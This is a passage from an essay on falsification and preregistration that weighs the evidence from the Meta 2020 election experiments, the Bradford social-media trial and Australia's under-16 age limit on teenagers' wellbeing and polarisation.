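A test is severe if the evidence is much more probable with the hypothesis than on background knowledge alone, meaning what everyone accepts for the moment. Popper also wanted the evidence to have a probability well below one half on background knowledge alone, and he wanted the hypothesis to compete with an accepted rival that predicts something else. Meehl's example of a worthless theory shows how demanding this is. In a very precise study, a prediction of direction has a probability of about one half without any theory, so a hypothesis can make the predicted result at most about twice as probable. If the prediction had only a one-in-twenty chance on background knowledge, the hypothesis could make the result up to 20 times as probable.

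Popper's ratio takes no account of what the researchers did in private. Suppose they ran dozens of tests, reported one, and then invented a hypothesis to fit its result. Mayo would say that the hypothesis had not passed a severe test. On Rubin's reading, Popper would look only at the published hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge, and might still find the test severe. Popper expected scientists to be biased and relied on their rivals to criticise them. Rubin concludes that a record of the original plan adds nothing to a judgement of severity in Popper's sense.

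Mayo answers that Popper asked people to try sincerely to find flaws in a claim, and that those who pick out favourable results are not doing so. Rubin replies that Popper did not mean sincerity as a state of mind. Rubin seems right about the formula, but he acknowledges in a footnote that Popper demanded criteria of refutation laid down beforehand, adding only that researchers could revise them later. A failure condition in a preregistration is such a criterion, and a dated record shows whether anyone has revised it. The record is also useful under Popper's formula itself, because finding one striking result in 40 attempts is much less surprising than finding it in one, and critics who don't know about the other 39 will overestimate how improbable the finding was.

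Rubin's second argument is that when researchers depart from their preregistered plan, readers can judge the study's severity no better than if the researchers had not preregistered it. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison", because sensible researchers change course when something unexpected happens. They may have planned a standard t-test, for example, which assumes that the scores in both groups are equally spread out, and switch to a version without that assumption when the data violate it. But Mayo's severity depends on how a procedure would perform over many repetitions. In some of these the researchers would use the first test, in others the second, and in others they would make some change that nobody has thought of yet. The chance of at least one false alarm in k independent tests is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the chance for one test, but here nobody knows k,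 so nobody can calculate it. Rubin cites reviews that found at least one departure in 59 to 93 percent of preregistered psychology studies and 84 percent of neuroscience articles.

According to Rubin, Lakens has proposed that other researchers can still judge whether a departure from the plan made the test more or less severe, by considering which other analyses were defensible and what results they give. Rubin objects that this ignores the changes the researchers would have made with different data. He is right in strict logic, but an unknown error rate may still be small. Even if the two t-tests were independent, using both would raise the chance of a false alarm only from 5 to about 10 percent, and because they nearly always agree in practice, the increase is far smaller. Readers who know about the switch can also run both tests themselves, but without a plan on record they may not know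 there was a switch. Rubin's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a preregistration when the researchers changed the main outcome or the failure condition, but it gives much less reason to worry about a small, open correction.

Rubin also warns that researchers may become so attached to a published plan that they ignore good criticism of it or miss something more informative in their data. Someone who has committed to counting all nights may hesitate to say that a heatwave spoiled the second week's data. The remedy is to report the planned analysis and the improved one side by side, labelling each.

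### A form for checking published claims

Most published studies have no failure condition that a reader can look up. *Evaluate What Is Claimed to Be Confirmed* (Höfler, Kräplin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Falsification Assessment Form to help readers, reviewers and researchers work out whether a claim could have failed. The user writes down one claim that a paper presents as confirmed, then answers questions about whether the hypothesis is ambiguous, whether the researchers had undisclosed freedom in processing the data, which analysis tests the prediction, and what else could explain the result. Another question is which results would have led to the opposite conclusion, and trying to answer it shows whether a failure condition is missing. The last part of the form covers preregistration, open data and similar safeguards.

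For Przybylski and Weinstein's study, the form's question about opposite results would have a clear answer, because the researchers had said how they would interpret a correlation around 0.21. Under "alternative explanations", a user might write that adjusting for temperament could have hidden a real effect. The form does not cover meta-analyses, so it would help less with the argument between Hull and Ferguson. It also does not apply to exploratory claims.

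The form lists possible problems but gives no score. Höfler and colleagues explain that a score would have to be the probability that a false hypothesis fails, which nobody can calculate for a realistic study because it depends on unknown biases and on choices the researchers didn't report. They can calculate this probability, called severity, only for idealised cases. With one unbiased test at the 5 percent level, the severity for a claim that there is an effect is 95 percent. If researchers may choose among many hypotheses, measures and analyses, severity can fall close to zero, which makes the claim practically unfalsifiable.

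So far there is little evidence about how well the form works. The developers invited more than a hundred experts to comment on a draft and received 19 responses, of which eight called it too long or too complex. Only five respondents confirmed that they had filled it in. The developers then shortened the form, and five of them tried it on a paper that claimed, from a survey of 95,545 Chinese pupils, that school bullying results in poor psychological conditions. The five agreed on most of the yes-or-no questions but not on whether the hypothesis made a clear prediction, partly because some thought the claim was about causes and others did not. Höfler and colleagues welcome such differences, since several assessors will notice more problems than one would. But because assessors can disagree, a critic can't settle an argument by saying that a study failed the form.

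## The Facebook and Instagram experiments around the 2020 US election

During the 2020 US presidential election campaign, Meta and academics from about a dozen American universities ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. They wanted to find out whether the platforms affect what Americans believe, how they vote and how much they dislike the other party. The experiments used random assignment, preregistered plans and tens of thousands of consenting participants, which avoided most of the weaknesses of the video-game research. Most found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Researchers have argued ever since over how much they can conclude about society from these results.

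### Who controlled what

The academics chose the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an account by CSMaP, the New York University research centre to which one of the project's leaders belongs. The lead academic authors made the final decisions on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta paid for the research, and its employees drew the samples, altered the feeds and helped write the analysis code. The academics took no pay for the work, although several had other financial ties to the company.

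The researchers registered their analysis plans before the data became available. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people left the platforms. The researchers filed the plan for this experiment on 22 September 2020 and updated it on 3 November, the day before the main follow-up survey began. They named their outcomes, sample, subgroups and statistical model. They also committed to calling a result significant only if its q-value, a p-value adjusted for the number of tests, was below 0.05. This rule did not set a smallest effect of interest.

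### Three months with a different feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use algorithms to choose and order the posts each user sees. In one experiment, researchers showed some users the newest posts first instead. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce issue polarisation, the distance between the two parties' supporters on policy. The prediction failed, and Princeton SPIA (2023), the school of lead author Andrew Guess, reported no significant change in issue polarisation, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is the gap between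 how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

In another experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Their beliefs and opinions did not measurably change.

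Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the worry that people on social media live in echo chambers. They studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a randomly chosen half, posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning were ranked lower in the feed. The average user in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average user in the treated group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side replaced some of the missing like-minded posts, but posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more.

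None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. Using equivalence tests, Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on all eight. They labelled these tests exploratory, so they had not committed to that limit beforehand, and 0.12 is not obviously negligible. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the US has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.12 would equal nearly six years of growth. The evidence on affective polarisation itself is much stronger, because the sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019, or less than one year's growth. The least certain result was for vote choice and opinions of the candidates. Treated users moved 0.056 towards their own side on this measure, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111.

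In another of the project's experiments, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The samples included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers again found no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

### Five weeks without Facebook or Instagram

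Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram entirely. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent, the deactivation group, were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest, the control group, were offered $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The comparison therefore covers the last five weeks, and everyone in it had already deactivated an account. On a typical day during that time, 15 to 20 percent of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with about 90 percent of the control group.

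The table gives the 95 percent intervals for the effect of staying away. The first four rows are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Off Facebook | Off Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.062 to just below 0 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| Issue polarisation | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge | −0.069 to 0.003 | −0.028 to 0.050 |
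| Turnout, in percentage points | Within about ±1.6 | Within about ±1.6 |
| Vote (Trump = 1, Biden = −1, other or none = 0) | −0.046 to −0.005 | −0.012 to 0.034 |

These intervals exclude large effects of five weeks' absence, but several are compatible with small ones. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031, or about a year and a half of its growth, and the data are also consistent with a reduction twice as large. The unadjusted p-value was 0.049, but the q-value was 0.189, so by the agreed rule the researchers had not detected an effect, though they had not shown that there was none. Allcott and colleagues concluded that any contribution Facebook makes to polarisation is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up.

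The result on votes also missed the threshold, with a q-value of 0.076. Leaving Facebook moved the two-party vote within the sample by an estimated 1.16 percentage points towards Biden, which could decide a close election. But opinions of Trump hardly changed, and Allcott and colleagues point out that such a small change would predict a much smaller shift in votes. The clearest political effect was on participation, which fell by 0.167 standard deviations off Facebook and 0.090 off Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online.

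The same participants also reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of the three by 0.060 standard deviations. The p-value was below 0.001, which implies a 95 percent interval no wider than about 0.02 to 0.10, and the result easily passed the adjusted threshold. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, but the q-value was 0.139. The plan had listed emotional state as a secondary outcome.

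These are small gains. The average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved emotional state by 0.27. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, at 0.111, but this comes from an exploratory analysis. About three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps, so the experiment tested swapping one app for another more than putting the phone away. Still, the Facebook result fits earlier work. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its result with previous ones and found a gain of 0.05.

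### The emergency changes to the feed

While the feed experiments were running, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, intended to slow the spread of false claims about the election. These changes altered the algorithm that the control group was using. The paper on the chronological feed did not report them, and other researchers objected in 2024 that this omission could mislead readers. The paper's abstract stated that a chronological feed increased the amount of untrustworthy content people saw, which suggests that Facebook's usual algorithm shows them less of it. But the algorithm may have been showing less untrustworthy content than usual in those weeks, so the experiment might have had a different result in an ordinary month.

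Guess and his co-authors stood by their results. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had already cautioned in their paper that results could differ under other conditions.

The reply is adequate for the narrow claim, because both groups used Facebook in the same weeks and so the emergency changes did not make the comparison between them unfair. But the changes meant that the experiment measured the effect of an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm instead of the normal one, and readers needed to know that. Their effect on the findings about attitudes is less clear. If they removed some of the most divisive posts, leaving the algorithm may have changed attitudes less than it normally would. The deactivation experiment is less exposed to this problem because accounts came back on 4 November, the day after the election.

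Preregistration could not have prevented the dispute, because it commits researchers to an analysis but doesn't stop a company from changing its product. Independence from the company doesn't solve the problem either. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help, and they warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

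### From individuals to society

Even if the estimates are right for the people in the experiments, it doesn't follow that Facebook has not polarised American society. Nyhan and colleagues call like-minded sources "not polarizing" in their title, but say in the text that they could not measure the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years. Allcott and colleagues also warn that if many people left at once, news outlets and sources of information might change too.

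Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025, revised April 2026) that these are more than ordinary limitations. They argue that experiments that randomly assign individuals cannot by themselves show how social media affects a society, and will usually underestimate the effect. They give four reasons.

A collective outcome can differ from the sum of the effects on individuals. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment on Facebook during the 2010 congressional elections, in which researchers randomised messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million users and matched 6 million of them to public voting records. The messages led to about 60,000 additional votes among recipients and about 280,000 among their close friends. A study that compared only those who got the message with those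 who didn't would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

This shows that the gap can be large, but not that it is large for polarisation. If the same multiplier applied to the deactivation estimate, 0.031 would become about 0.18, or more than eight years of growth. But attitudes may not spread between friends as voting does, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that feedback can shrink or reverse an effect. Future studies could measure effects on friends, as the turnout experiment did, because Meta knows who is friends with whom among all its users.

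Spillover is a related problem. Users with a chronological feed still see what their friends share, and the friends found many of those posts through the algorithm. The algorithm therefore still partly influences the treated group, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. Similarly, a teenager who quits social media on their own still has friends who use it.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down their feeds for ten days. Their feelings towards the other party shifted more than in the Meta experiments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this difference may be partly due to spillover, which they suggest affected this treatment less because it acted on the posts themselves. That is possible, but the experiments also differed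 in platform, year and content. Their explanation becomes testable if they predict that, on the same platform, re-ranking by content will shift feelings more than re-ranking by source.

A newer experiment suggests that the gain from re-ranking is modest. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ways of re-ranking feeds and, in a preregistered analysis pooling all five, found a statistically significant fall in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations. The estimated fall from deactivating Facebook was slightly larger, at 0.031, but counted as no detectable effect. The two results hardly conflict, even though they were reported differently.

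The third objection is that withdrawing a technology may not reverse its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine researchers who ask long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users will be about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't show that the app taught them nothing. Similarly, taking Facebook away for five weeks may not undo the effects of ten years of use. Nyhan and colleagues had already raised this possibility, explaining that for ethical reasons they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it.

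Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X directly tested this objection. In 2023 they assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the same index by only 0.02. The p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal of the 0.12 shift. Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists, while those who left it kept following the accounts they already had, which likely explains the difference.

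Users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry. The experiment is good evidence that a withdrawal study can miss a real effect on opinions. It does not show this for affective polarisation, which did not change in either direction. When the algorithm was switched on, the estimate for an index of partisanship and affective polarisation was −0.004, with an interval of roughly ±0.04. Someone who thinks withdrawal studies hide an effect on polarisation could have expected to see it here, at least within seven weeks.

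The last objection is that feedback can change an effect over time, or even reverse it. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a trial of that length might make smoking look healthy. YouTube's algorithm learns from what people watch, and its recommendations then shape their tastes. A short experiment measures only part of this cycle. The objection is sound, but it doesn't favour either side until someone predicts which way the effect will change and how long that will take.

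### What would count against the claim of harm?

Anyone who believes that social media polarises society could use these four objections to dismiss every unwelcome result. They would repeat Adler's mistake if they cited the experiments that find harm and blamed spillover or short duration whenever an experiment finds none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not do this, and they call the evidence on social media inconclusive. But they expect the errors mostly to push estimates towards zero, which makes it easy for others to treat a null result as a hidden positive one.

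Their answer is triangulation, or comparing studies that rely on different assumptions. If experiments, natural experiments and long-running observation all agree, a flaw in any one method is unlikely to explain the result. Research on emotional state provides a small example. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that it worsened students' mental health. Because the study covered whole campuses of new users, it largely avoids the problems of withdrawal and spillover. However, Facebook was then a very different product, without a news feed. The deactivation experiments have other weaknesses, but they also suggest that using Facebook worsens emotional state.

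Triangulation tests a claim only if disagreement between methods would count against it. Otherwise, people can set aside the methods whose results don't fit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose assigning whole communities or networks of friends to the same treatment, which would be a clearer test. Platforms already do this when they test new features, and researchers have done it with Reddit communities and municipalities. If spillover hides most of the effect, the same change to the feed should have a larger effect when everyone in a community gets it than when scattered individuals do.

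Suppose researchers gave 100 communities a less divisive feed for a year, left the feed unchanged in another 100, and surveyed 500 people in each. If 2 percent of the variation in affective polarisation lay between communities, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 0.021 standard deviations. The objectors could agree beforehand that a reduction of less than 0.06 standard deviations, or about three years' growth in polarisation, would count against their claim. If the new feed had no effect, the trial would rule out a reduction of 0.06 nearly nine times in ten. The objectors could then no longer attribute the earlier null results to spillover within communities or to feedback that takes a few months.

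They could still say that the damage was done years before the trial and that no change to the feed will reverse it. No withdrawal experiment could test that claim, so they would have to use historical evidence instead. For example, they could predict that polarisation rose sooner where people took up Facebook sooner, and accept that they were wrong if it did not.

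## The Bradford trial and the Australian age limit on social media

Governments have begun to act on the claim that social media harms teenagers' mental health while researchers still dispute it. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The claim can mean that the average teenager would be less anxious with less social media, that a vulnerable minority suffers badly while most come to no harm, or that social media has changed teenage life so much that even those who stay off it are worse off. A result that contradicts one version may be consistent with the others, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

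### Why correlations did not settle it

Researchers first looked for an answer in large surveys. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys of about 355,000 American and British teenagers. They tested how much the result depended on choices every researcher has to make, such as which questions to count as measures of "wellbeing" and "technology use", and which other traits to adjust for. For one survey they counted more than 600 million defensible combinations, and they ran about 20,000 of them. This method, called specification curve analysis, shows all the results together, so researchers can't report only the most striking one. The typical link between technology use and wellbeing was negative but tiny, and technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing. The link with regularly eating potatoes was nearly as negative, and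 the link with wearing glasses was more negative. In effect, Orben and Przybylski estimated Meehl's crud factor for these data and found that technology use hardly stood out from it.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 and published a fuller reanalysis in 2022. They argued that Orben and Przybylski's choice of specifications had hidden the harm. Orben and Przybylski had pooled boys with girls and social media with television and other screens, and many of their analyses adjusted for things that social media might affect, such as how teenagers get on with their parents. Among girls, Twenge and Haidt's team found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between social media use and poor mental health, larger than the correlation between binge drinking and poor mental health.

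Twenge and Haidt have the stronger argument about which effect to measure. Someone who worries about girls on Instagram has predicted nothing about boys watching television, so an average over both is a poor test of that worry. Twenge and Haidt had also both singled out girls before 2019, so it is hard to dismiss the distinction as an ad hoc change.

The two sides also describe effect sizes in ways that leave different impressions. If a fifth of girls are depressed, a correlation of 0.2 implies a depression rate of about 24 percent in the half who use social media more and 16 percent in the half who use it less. The same correlation sounds negligible when described as explaining 4 percent of the variation. At Orben and Przybylski's figure of 0.4 percent of the variation, the rates would be about 21 and 19 percent.

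As with violent games, the cause could also run the other way, with anxiety leading girls to turn to their phones. Earlier work by Orben's group found that adolescents with a mental health condition spend 50 minutes more on social media on a typical day, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, and that fits either direction of cause. Following children over time is of limited help, because a lot changes at once as they grow up. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which draws on an Australian cohort of 1,195, social media use and mental health problems both tended to increase through the teenage years, but exam pressure and late nights presumably increased too.

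Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations. A small association is compatible with no harm, a small harm to everyone, or serious harm to a few.

### What Haidt's side has put at risk

Haidt made his most definite prediction in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He proposed four reforms: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and much more unsupervised play. He expected substantial improvements in adolescent mental health within two years if most parents and schools in a community adopted all four.

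Unlike most claims in this debate, this prediction has a deadline. But it has no number, so people could disagree about whether an improvement was "substantial". It also covers four reforms together, so it does not commit Haidt to any result from one of them alone. Australian states had already banned phones in public schools when the age limit began, but nobody has made parents delay smartphones or send their children out to play. If Australian teenagers are no happier in December 2027, Haidt could fairly say that Australia had not adopted all four reforms.

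Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch made a more useful commitment in 2024, while disputing a meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist who also took part in the argument over violent games. Ferguson had pooled experiments in which people cut down on social media, and he found no clear benefit. Haidt and Rausch answered that very short experiments mostly pick up withdrawal symptoms, and that people who cut down for several weeks did tend to feel better. This argument commits them to expecting an improvement in a good trial lasting several weeks. If such a trial finds none, they can no longer explain the result by short duration, at least in the way they first argued.

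Haidt also often asks critics for another explanation of why teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries in the early 2010s. The question is reasonable, but a critic's failure to answer it is weak evidence for his theory, because a critic can show that a proposed cause doesn't have the claimed effects without knowing the true cause of the trend.

### The Bradford trial

Orben now leads a trial of about the right length with Dan Lewer, a public health doctor at the Born in Bradford research programme. They call it IRL, short for "in real life". Cambridge, where Orben works, describes a study of around 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in ten schools in Bradford, a city in northern England. Its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), gives a target of 4,500 pupils in 10 to 12 schools.

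The researchers will randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups, so that each school has at least one in each arm. Pupils in the treated year groups install an app that limits them to one hour of social media a day and blocks it between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. The limit covers TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, YouTube and four other platforms. It excludes WhatsApp and other messaging apps because families in Bradford rely on them to stay in touch. Pupils in the control year groups install the same app, but it only records their use. After six weeks the researchers will compare anxiety in the two arms, using pupils' own answers to the anxiety questions in the RCADS-25, a standard questionnaire. Depression and general wellbeing are secondary outcomes, and about 30 pupils will also give interviews.

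The trial has no results yet. When the researchers registered it on 9 July 2026, they had not started recruiting for the full study, although they had planned a feasibility study for the spring and summer. They intended to enrol pupils from 7 September 2026 to the end of March 2027 and to finish the analyses by the middle of summer 2027.

Randomising by year group, as in the larger sleep trial, deals with part of the objection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised against experiments on scattered individuals. Some spillover will remain, because siblings and teammates in other year groups keep their normal access, and a control pupil whose friends in the year above are less active online may also spend less time there. Both would shrink the measured difference. The researchers could have randomised whole schools instead, but with only 10 to 12 schools, a chance difference between them could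 have hidden the effect.

The registry entry specifies the main outcome, the questionnaire and the date of measurement. But it does not explain the sample size of 4,500 pupils, and it does not state the smallest effect of interest or what result would count as failure. Its stated objective is only to estimate the restriction's effect on anxiety, so the trial still needs a claim to test. A detailed analysis plan could state one before the results are in.

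By a rough calculation, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction in anxiety of about 0.13 standard deviations. This assumes that 36 year groups of 125 pupils take part, every pupil completes both questionnaires, and 1 percent of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups. The standard error of the difference between the arms would then be about 0.045 standard deviations. If the true effect were only 0.06, the size of the gain in emotional state among adults who left Facebook, the trial would miss it about three times in four. The researchers can improve these odds by adjusting for each pupil's initial anxiety, but they would probably still miss an effect of 0.06 about half the time.

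A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore be weak evidence against small harms. It could be much stronger evidence against the harm that Twenge and Haidt infer from their correlations. Suppose the correlation among girls is 0.15 and social media causes all of it. Born in Bradford's research suggests that teenagers as young as 13 use social media apps for about three hours a day on average, so the cap should remove about two hours. If two hours is also the standard deviation of use, girls' anxiety should fall by about 0.15 standard deviations. The standard error for girls alone would be about 0.054. If the cap had no effect, the trial would rule out a fall that large nearly nine times in ten.

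Haidt's side could adopt that as a failure condition now. They would have to accept some auxiliary assumptions, for instance that six weeks is long enough and that a correlation measured mostly with questions about low mood and wellbeing also holds for anxiety. If they think these assumptions are wrong, it would help if they said so before the summer of 2027.

### What a null result in Bradford would leave open

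If the trial finds no reduction in anxiety, the obvious excuse will be that pupils got round the limit. The researchers will be able to partly check this, because the app records social media use in both arms. A recorded fall from three hours a day to one would make the excuse hard to sustain, though pupils may have moved to a laptop or an old phone without the app. If recorded use falls by only 20 minutes a day, the trial will have tested only the effect of that small reduction.

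Even if every pupil kept to the cap, the trial could find no effect although social media does harm. The cap still allows an hour a day, which is enough time to see a video about self-harm or receive an abusive message. If the damage comes from a few bad experiences and depends little on the number of hours, cutting the hours may not prevent much of it. Six weeks of reduced use may also be too short to undo the effects of years of use. Harm to a minority could also be too diluted to detect in the average. If 5 percent of pupils became less anxious by half a standard deviation and the others did not change, average anxiety would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, which this trial could not distinguish from zero. The researchers plan to look separately at pupils who already have heightened anxiety, which is a sensible place to start, but a minority not defined in advance would be much harder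 to find.

Someone who falls back on one of these explanations has to give up another claim. A parent who says only a vulnerable few suffer can't also cite the average teenager's anxiety as evidence of harm, and a campaigner who says the damage is permanent has no reason to expect an age limit to help today's 15-year-olds.

A positive result would also need careful interpretation. The registry lists the trial as masked, but pupils will notice whether their apps stop working at 9 p.m. They report their own anxiety, and many will have heard from parents, teachers and newspapers that less social media should make them feel better. That expectation alone could produce a small improvement on a questionnaire, an example of Popper's Oedipus effect. The researchers also plan to measure school absences, which would be harder for such expectations to change.

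### The first months of the Australian age limit

Australia's law applies to a whole country at once, so in principle it could test the versions of the claim that a six-week trial can't. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and 11 academic advisers, including Orben. In November and December 2025, mostly before the law took effect, the regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. It has registered the study publicly on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers post plans and data.

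The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (July 2026) gives results for a subset of these families who answered again in March and April. The table covers the 803 children who were still under 16.

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
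| Thought that most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The 81.5 percent figure that newspapers emphasized makes the law look slightly less effective than it was, because the law covers accounts and a child can watch YouTube without one. YouTube was by far the most popular platform, used by 73.6 percent of children. Account ownership is the fairer measure. Of all the children, 37 percent had an account at both times, which is about seven in ten of those who had one at the start. Only about one child in eight went from having an account to having none, and most of them kept using a restricted platform without one.

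Among children who still had an account, half said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 percent said the account listed them as 16 or over. eSafety mainly blames the platforms, but as the regulator it has an interest in where the blame falls, and a false birth date is partly the child's doing. Independent researchers also found that compliance was poor. In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same period. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, although about two-thirds had come across an age check, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

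eSafety collected a further wave of data in June and July and scheduled another for November and December, but as of early December 2026 it had published neither. A smaller study suggests that little had changed by the middle of the year. In Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University describe a July survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. They spent about as much time on social media each day as a different group had in February 2024. With 136 people the estimates are rough, and the groups answered at different times of year, but the result agrees with the larger surveys.

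### Why unchanged wellbeing does not refute the harm claim

eSafety found no change in children's wellbeing, psychological distress, self-esteem or sleep quality after three months. A critic of the law might take this as evidence that social media was never harmful. The inference fails, because the prediction that wellbeing would rise also depended on the auxiliary assumption that the law would take children off social media, and the surveys show that this assumption was mostly false.

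The survey had little chance of detecting even a large benefit from losing social media accounts. Suppose that losing all accounts would raise a child's wellbeing by 0.20 standard deviations, a large effect in this field. The share of children with an account fell by 10.3 percentage points, so average wellbeing would have risen by about 0.103 × 0.20, or 0.02. If children's scores in the two surveys correlate at 0.6, the standard error of the average change among 803 children is about 0.03. eSafety counted only results with p below 0.01 as significant, so it would have detected this improvement about 3 times in 100. If every account had disappeared, average wellbeing would have risen by about 0.10, and the survey would have detected the improvement about three times in four.

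The test is weaker still because girls' use of social media barely changed after the law, and Haidt's side expects girls to suffer most of the harm and so to gain most from cutting down. The share of girls using restricted platforms fell only from 84.2 percent to 81.9 percent, and they used social media as often as before, while boys cut down a little.

People often blame non-compliance after the fact to rescue a hypothesis, and it is fair to ask whether eSafety is doing this. The eSafety Commissioner's report on methods, *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), lists platforms' compliance among the most critical assumptions behind the law and states that without it "the causal link between outputs and outcomes breaks down". The report came out in the same month as the disappointing results, so it is weak evidence that eSafety made this assumption beforehand. But eSafety had already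 asked children about their accounts in the baseline survey, so it clearly meant to check compliance. It also measured compliance separately from wellbeing, which gives its explanation independent evidence and makes it much better than one supported only by the disappointing results.

The explanation also leads to a new prediction, as Popper required. If poor compliance is why nothing changed, wellbeing should improve once platforms start removing accounts in earnest. eSafety announced a move towards enforcement on 31 March 2026, so later surveys may provide the test. But unchanged wellbeing could be blamed on poor compliance indefinitely. eSafety says it will revise its theory of how the law works as new insights emerge, and warns that small effects are not necessarily unimportant. Both positions are reasonable, but together they make it possible to count any small improvement as success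 and blame any lack of improvement on the platforms. eSafety could prevent this by stating, in the preregistered analysis plans it has promised, how far and for how long account-holding must fall before unchanged wellbeing would count against the theory.

Supporters who claim that the law improves children's mental health can't set non-compliance aside as a fault in the experiment, because a law includes its enforcement. In the terms of the sleep study, this policy claim concerns everyone who received the app, whereas the harm claim concerns those who kept it running. The unchanged wellbeing is therefore evidence against any large, quick benefit from the law as platforms applied it in its first three months. The evidence is modest, because eSafety did not expect wellbeing to change so soon and the law may become more effective. As Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a commentary on Barnes's study,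 quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". These surveys can't show whether a government should wait for proof of benefit before it legislates.

### How the evaluation could still test the harm claim

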